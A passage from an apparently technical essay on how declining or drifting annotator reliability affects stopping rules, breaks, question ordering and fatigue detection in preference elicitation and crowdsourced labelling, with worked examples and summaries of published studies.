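| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0 | 77% |

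A fall from 80% to 60% removes nine-tenths of the information in an answer. The last column shows the danger of missing this fall. If the system still uses 80% when the true value is 60%, two "A" answers raise its confidence to 96% and end the session at a 95% threshold, although the correct figure is only 77%.

If the fall in reliability is known, the system should usually stop at a lower level of confidence. The one-step rule stops at a belief of 77% when answers are 80% reliable, but at 67% when they are 70% reliable, because a less reliable answer is less likely to be worth asking for.

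### The rules under a steep decline

Suppose reliability is 80% for the first answer and drops five points with each further answer, so that the person is guessing from the seventh answer on. This decline is far steeper than in the choice experiments, where reliability fell by perhaps a point or two over 30 answers. At that rate the two "total" columns below would be almost identical, while the steeper decline shows which rules are sensitive to falling reliability. In every row except the last, the system does not account for the decline.

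| Rule | Total, steady 80% | Total, falling | Questions, falling | Wrong choices, falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 40% |
| Fixed budget of one | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1 | 20% |
| Fixed budget of three | 1.94 | 2.45 | 3 | 15.5% |
| One-step rule | 1.75 | 2.12 | 1.8 | 15.9% |
| 95% threshold | 1.45 | 3.07 | 4.7 | 16.5% |
| Regret rule with a tolerance of two | 1.61 | 4.11 | 7.1 | 19.7% |
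| Best plan, knowing the decline | 1.45 | 2.09 | 1.6 | 16.1% |

The 95% threshold falls from joint best to worse than either budget. When the annotator's answers contradict each other, the system asks for more, and those extra answers are the least reliable. The system calculates an error rate of about 3% when the true rate is 16.5%. The regret rule, which stops only when one answer leads by three, does even worse than asking nothing.

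Earlier, when reliability was 65% throughout, the threshold still beat a budget of three questions. The budget wins here because questioning stops before the person gives their worst answers. A cap on questions therefore protects against fatigue, but not against a person who was unreliable all along.

The one-step rule comes close to the best plan, but partly by luck. It tends to stop too soon, and with the true reliabilities it would stop after the first answer, for a total of 2.30. Because it overestimates the second answer's reliability, it continues after a "B", which partly corrects for this tendency.

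The best plan stops if the first answer is "A". If it is "B", the system asks again, stops if it gets another "B", and otherwise asks a third question and follows that answer. If her reliability were steady, the system would have asked another question after a first "A". The belief at which to stop now depends on how many questions she has answered, so a single fixed threshold is no longer the best rule.

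### Thresholds that nobody can reach

Giving the system the right response model creates another problem for confidence thresholds. Suppose the first answer is 80% reliable and each later answer has half the log-odds weight of the one before, where the log-odds weight is the logarithm of the number that multiplies or divides the odds. The next three answers are then 67%, 59% and 54% reliable.

Four unanimous "A" answers bring the belief in A to just over 95%, but the belief in B can never reach a 95% threshold. However many answers she gives, their weights add up to no more than twice the first weight, so together they can multiply the odds by at most 16. The odds on B start at 1 to 1.5, so they can never pass 10.7 to 1, which is a belief of 91%.

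A single "B" among the first four answers also means the system can never reach 95% confidence in A. Only about 11% of sessions would ever end. In the rest, the system would keep asking questions even after the person's answers had become almost pure noise.

A threshold rule therefore needs a second way to stop, just as it does when the questions don't bear on the choice. This can be a cap on the number of questions or a check on what the remaining answers are worth. Here the best plan is to ask one question and stop. After a first "A", the odds on A are 6 to 1, and the remaining answers can divide them by at most 4, so they can't change the choice. After a first "B", the remaining answers could narrowly reverse the choice, but together they are worth only about 0.12, which is less than the cost of one question.

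### Whether the stopping theorem survives

Bıyık and colleagues' theorem, under which a system should stop when every question costs more than the information it provides, assumes constant reliability. Their proof for fixed lists of questions still holds if reliability can only fall and costs can only rise. Diminishing returns already limit the information gained from a later question at the same reliability, and lower reliability reduces it further. A 60% reliable answer is equivalent to an 80% reliable answer reversed at random one time in three, and random reversals can't add information. The travel-site counterexample still applies to plans that adapt to the answers.

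This argument treats fatigue as extra random mistakes. It can fail if fatigue instead lowers β in the logistic model. Suppose we know that someone prefers A and want to learn how strongly. At a very high β she always answers "A", which reveals nothing about the strength of her preference. At a lower β she sometimes answers "B" if her preference is weak, so her answers become more informative.

A more practical problem for the proof is that people can recover with rest. Suppose a tired person's answers are 60% reliable and a question costs the equivalent of 0.05 bits. The question gains at most 0.03 bits, so by the theorem we should stop. After a rest that restores 80% reliability, the same question could gain 0.28 bits, for a net 0.23. Pausing is better than stopping if the pause costs less than 0.23 bits. The last line of the proof compares every later question with the best one available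 now, and this comparison fails if later answers can be more reliable. Practice causes the same failure if it makes the second answer more reliable than the first.

### Drift

Fatigue makes additional answers less useful, but drift can make them harmful. Suppose a person rates the same kind of item repeatedly and the system averages her ratings. Each rating has random error with a variance of 1, and her standard moves by 0.05 each time, so the t-th rating is too high by 0.05t. The mean squared error of the average of n ratings is

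error = 1/n + [0.05 × (n + 1)/2]².

The first term is random error, which shrinks as ratings accumulate. The second is the square of the average bias, which grows.

| Ratings | Error the system expects | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

The error is smallest at nine ratings, so the system should stop there even if questions are free. A system that ignores drift calculates only the first term, which gives it no reason to stop. If the standard drifts at a tenth of the speed, the best number of ratings rises only to 43.

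The system could instead fit a straight line to the ratings and use it to estimate where she started. But having to estimate the slope as well makes that estimate less precise, so this method needs 25 ratings to beat a plain average of nine ratings, and it works only if the drift is steady.

The calculation also assumes that her original standard is the right one. If she is still working out what she thinks, as the transport surveys and Keswani and colleagues suggest some people do, we should trust her later ratings and treat the early ones as the source of bias. A stopping rule can't determine which standard is right, so someone has to decide, for instance by asking her to compare an early rating with a late one and say which she stands by.

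A break may do little to correct drift, since an annotator's new standard can persist overnight. Showing the annotator the same few reference examples at the start of each session is a more direct remedy, provided the project team knows their correct ratings.

### Stop, pause, switch or reorder

When someone tires, a break can be an alternative to ending the session. Suppose the reliability of the person in the two-option example has fallen to 60%, the belief in A is still 60%, and a break would cost 0.5 and restore her reliability to 80% for the rest of the session.

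| Option | Expected loss plus costs |
|---|---|
| Stop and choose A | 4.00 |
| Carry on asking her while she is tired | 3.93 |
| Take the break, then ask | 1.95 |

The break is worth taking, and would be even if it cost almost five times as much. But its value depends on the system's current belief. If she had given one reliable "A" before tiring, the belief would be 86% and the break would save only 0.43, less than it costs. If she had answered "B", it would save 1.38. A system should therefore ask tired users to come back only when the decision is still open.

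In paid annotation the work doesn't run out, so the problem is how often to pause. Suppose an annotator starts each session 80% reliable and loses one percentage point with every ten answers, and a break takes as long as ten answers. If half of the answers favour each option, she provides the most information per hour by pausing after 50 answers, when she is still about 75% reliable. If the break takes as long as 30 answers, she should pause after 80. In both cases she should pause once the next ten answers would provide less information than she averages in the same time over the whole cycle, including the break. Her answers are still useful at that point, but they would be more reliable after a break.

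Switching annotators gives the same benefit without the wait. An 80% reliable answer carries 2.3 times as much information as a 70% reliable one, so it is worth up to 2.3 times the price. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) extends Wald's test so that, after each answer, the procedure either stops or selects the next worker to ask. It models each worker with two fixed probabilities of labelling correctly, one for when the true label is 0 and one for when it is 1. To allow for fatigue, these would have to fall as the worker goes on and recover with rest. The method also assumes that the true label doesn't depend on who is asked, so it can't replace a tired user when the goal is to learn that user's own preferences.

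If a person's answers are going to become less reliable, the system should ask about the most important decisions first, which it can do without adding any questions. Suppose it has two decisions to make for someone, both with a starting belief of 60%, and a mistake loses 10 in one and 1 in the other. Her first answer is 80% reliable and her second is 70% reliable. Asking about the important decision first gives a total EVOI of 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1. The other order gives 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2.

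This conflicts with the advice to randomise question order, but that advice is for researchers who want to measure fatigue or spread its effects evenly. Neither is the goal when a system has to make a good decision for one person. If people need a question or two to get used to the task, an unimportant practice question can come first.

Fatigue also adds a hidden cost to every question. If a minor question lowers the reliability of the next, important one from 80% to 75%, the important question's EVOI falls from 2.0 to 1.5, and the minor question's real cost is 0.8 instead of 0.3. Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip Sequencing*, treated questionnaire design as a decision problem in which a planner weighs the cost of asking an item against how much it narrows down the quantity of interest. They acknowledged that an extra item lengthens the survey and may make other answers less reliable,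 but assumed for simplicity that this effect was negligible. That assumption is probably harmless in a short questionnaire, but in a long one it leads the planner to underestimate the cost of each additional item.

### Models that already include fatigue

Few published models let annotators' reliability change as they work. Herde and colleagues listed 21 models of annotator performance used to decide whom to ask, and 19 of them treat performance as constant. Of the remaining two, one lets an annotator's quality change by a random amount from one step to the next, and the other pairs the weakest annotator with the strongest so that the weaker one can learn. Neither assumes that quality declines with fatigue.

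In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) built a selector that scores 30 simulated annotators on past accuracy, current mood and fatigue, and gives the next item to the highest scorer. Fatigue starts once an annotator has done 50 labels within two consecutive periods of the same day, each about three or four hours long, and rises one level with every 20 more labels. Each level lowers the annotator's accuracy by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another. Mortágua found no measured value to use and chose these numbers as plausible guesses.

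The full version got about 37% more correct labels at the 2% rate, and 42% more at the 4% rate, than a selector that used past accuracy alone. Adding fatigue to a selector that already used mood produced gains of 16% and 24%. The accuracy of the classifiers trained on the labels improved much less, by about 2.5% and 3.7%.

The simulated annotators tired according to the same formula the selector used, so these results show that accounting for fatigue helps if the formula is right. The baseline was also easy to beat, because a selector that uses only past accuracy may keep choosing the same few people. Someone who received every item for two periods would do 408 labels and lose 36% or 72% of her accuracy. If all 30 annotators took turns, each would do about 14 labels in that time and nobody would tire. Mortágua didn't test simple rotation, which needs no fatigue model but would have used weaker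 annotators more often.

The simulation ran for two working days, or 1,224 labels, unless the classifier reached 99% accuracy first. Fatigue therefore affected who answered but not the stopping rule.

The best example of a fatigue curve estimated from real answers comes from epidemiology. In *Towards pandemic preparedness*, Dan, Tegegne and colleagues (2024) analysed a German survey that asked people how many others they had been in close contact with the day before. The survey ran in 33 waves from April 2020 to December 2021, and repeat participants reported fewer contacts than first-time participants. The researchers modelled this shortfall as a Hill function of the number of earlier participations, a curve that levels off at a maximum. They estimated the maximum shortfall at 58.5%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 82%.

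They then tested whether the curve could correct the data, using first-time participants in the same wave as the standard. Including all the repeat participants without a correction gave an average error of about 24%, while the corrected error stayed between about 9% and 15%.

They also looked at the effect of a fixed cap on participation:

| Most earlier participations allowed | Responses lost | Error without correction | Error with correction |
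|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.3% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 16.8% | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| 15 | 5.8% | 18.0% | 9.9% |

A strict cap worked slightly better than the correction but lost more than half the responses, while the correction kept nearly all of them. The same choice arises in annotation projects, between stopping people early and modelling how their answers change.

The curve itself doesn't apply to preference questions. It describes repeated surveys over weeks, not a single sitting, and counting contacts is an open recall task, the kind that fatigue affects most. Returning participants may also differ from new ones in ways the model doesn't capture. The effect also varied between groups and was especially strong among students and parents answering for their children, so using a single curve for everyone would leave some bias.

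The method, which has fresh and experienced people answer the same questions at the same time, is more useful than the curve. A labelling project can easily arrange this, but a system learning one user's tastes can't, because it can't observe how she would answer at that moment if she were fresh.

*Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) provides the most general framework. Its system controls a home's heating and asks the occupant how she would trade comfort against electricity prices. She can judge a temperature more easily and accurately while she is feeling it, or soon afterwards, so both the cost of a question and the error in her answer depend on current and recent conditions.

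Perrault and Boutilier proved that this problem, too, is a POMDP. The system's ordinary actions now affect what it can learn, because warming the house by a degree makes it easier to ask about that temperature. They give an example in which the system should accept a loss to reach a state where it can ask a useful question, even though the state has no other value. A rest break fits this description because it takes time and its only benefit is a better next answer. They didn't model tiredness, but adding it would only mean including the number of recent questions in the state. The computation would be harder, and someone would still have to supply the numbers.

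Other work lets the cost vary but not the reliability. Perrault and Boutilier describe earlier scheduling systems in which the cost of a question depends on the question and on what the system has already asked. *Preference Elicitation with Interdependency and User Bother Cost* (Le, Tabakhi and colleagues, 2018) presents one of these systems and tests it on scheduling smart devices in the home. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Gucsi, Tarapore and colleagues) instead limits how much a social robot may annoy the user. Choosing questions then resembles the knapsack problem of finding the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space. This fixed budget, measured in annoyance instead of questions, protects the user's patience, but the robot could still use the last of it on answers that are no longer reliable.

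### Noticing fatigue during the work

No model gives a trustworthy fatigue curve for preference questions, so project teams have to watch for fatigue themselves. They usually look at answers to repeated items and to anchor items with known answers, runs of identical labels, and response times.

An anchor item can catch someone who is consistently wrong, which a repeat cannot. *QAScore* (2022) describes a rating task that used both. Nine of the 20 questions in each set were for quality control, including repeats and deliberately bad questions, and the other 11 were ordinary.

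Most projects use fewer control questions. In *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld report that control questions typically make up 10–30% of the total, and they criticise such flat rates as arbitrary and wasteful. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who provides 100 labels would get 10 control questions and one who provides 10,000 would get only 100.

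Neither approach is likely to detect fatigue within a session. Suppose a rested annotator gets 80% of the anchors right, and the project wants to detect a fall to 60% four times out of five, with a false alarm one time in 20. By a standard calculation, it needs about 30 anchors from the period when she may be tired, or about 55 items that she judges twice in that period. Under the square-root rule, an annotator sees 30 anchors in 900 labels. To detect a fall to 75%, the project needs about 420 anchors. A project can therefore detect a large decline in a single annotator, but it has to pool the results of many annotators to detect a small one.

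Anchors have two further weaknesses. If the pool is small, workers see the same ones repeatedly and flag them. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can identify anchors collectively and pay more attention to them than to the other questions, which defeats the purpose. Also, when the questions are about preferences, only lopsided comparisons have undisputed answers, so a tired annotator may still reject an obviously bad response while guessing on all the close calls.

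*When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (Welz and Alfons, 2023) presents a method for finding the question at which a person stops paying attention. The method follows two signals through a questionnaire. The first measures runs of identical answers or of repeated patterns such as 1-2-3-1-2-3. The second measures how badly a neural network, trained on everyone's answers, reconstructs each of that person's answers. The method then tests statistically for a point where either signal changes.

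They tested it on 500 simulated people answering 300 personality questions, some of whom became careless partway through. The method rarely flagged attentive people, except when nearly everyone else was careless. It missed about 18–26% of the careless ones, and when it caught someone, its estimate of where the carelessness began was typically off by two or three questions. It almost always caught people who repeated an answer or a pattern. It missed more than half of those who began answering at random, and about three-quarters of those who started doing so in the first half of the questionnaire. Using runs alone did clearly worse on these people, since random answers produce no long runs.

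Welz and Alfons also applied the method to real answers from about 21,000 people who had completed a 300-item questionnaire. It flagged between 0.8% and 3.8% of them, depending on how strict the test was, and the change came about halfway through on average. The true share was probably higher, because an earlier researcher had already removed people with long runs of identical answers and the method misses many people who answer at random. Some of the flagged people had instead gone from careless to attentive.

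The method is better suited to cleaning data than to ending sessions, because it compares the answers before and after each point and so needs a fair number of careless answers to detect a change. A project can then keep a person's attentive answers and treat the rest as missing. The method rarely detects temporary lapses, and its statistical guarantees depend on long questionnaires. It also requires everyone to answer the same related questions, which annotators seldom do. A labelling project could replace the second signal with how unlikely each choice is under the current reward model, but it would risk discarding people for having unusual tastes.

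**Response times** are easy to record but hard to interpret. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers answered questions about what happened in videos. The time they spent had a correlation of 0.227 with the share of true events they found, which explains about 5% of the variation, and of 0.036 with the share of their reports that were right, which explains almost none. Very fast work can still be a reason to look more closely, because raters in *QAScore* who passed the quality checks usually took longer than those who failed.

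In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to judge ten pairs of AI responses each, with three people judging each pair. They blurred the text except where the reader pointed the mouse, so they could record what people read and for how long. When people spent longer reading, or moved back and forth more often between the prompt and the two responses, they agreed less with the others who judged the same pair. The researchers interpret this behaviour as uncertainty. A slow answer may therefore come from a careful annotator with a hard pair, as the kidney studies also suggest.

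How people used the time was more informative. In 54% of trials they returned to a part they had already read, most often in the response they went on to choose, and people who reread responses tended to agree more with others. Annotators also tended to skip the ends of responses. Gradually ceasing to reread and skipping more of each text would be better evidence of fatigue than a faster pace, since practice can also make people faster. But ten pairs per person are too few to show whether this happens, and people may also skip text because one response is obviously worse. Revealing text with a mouse is also extra work, so the monitoring itself might tire people.

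A project with many annotators doesn't need these signals to end individual sessions. It can randomly assign session lengths for a few weeks, pool everyone's answers to the repeated and anchor questions, and set a common limit at the point where the average answer is no longer worth paying for. It can then use the individual signals to catch the few people whose answers get much worse well before that limit.
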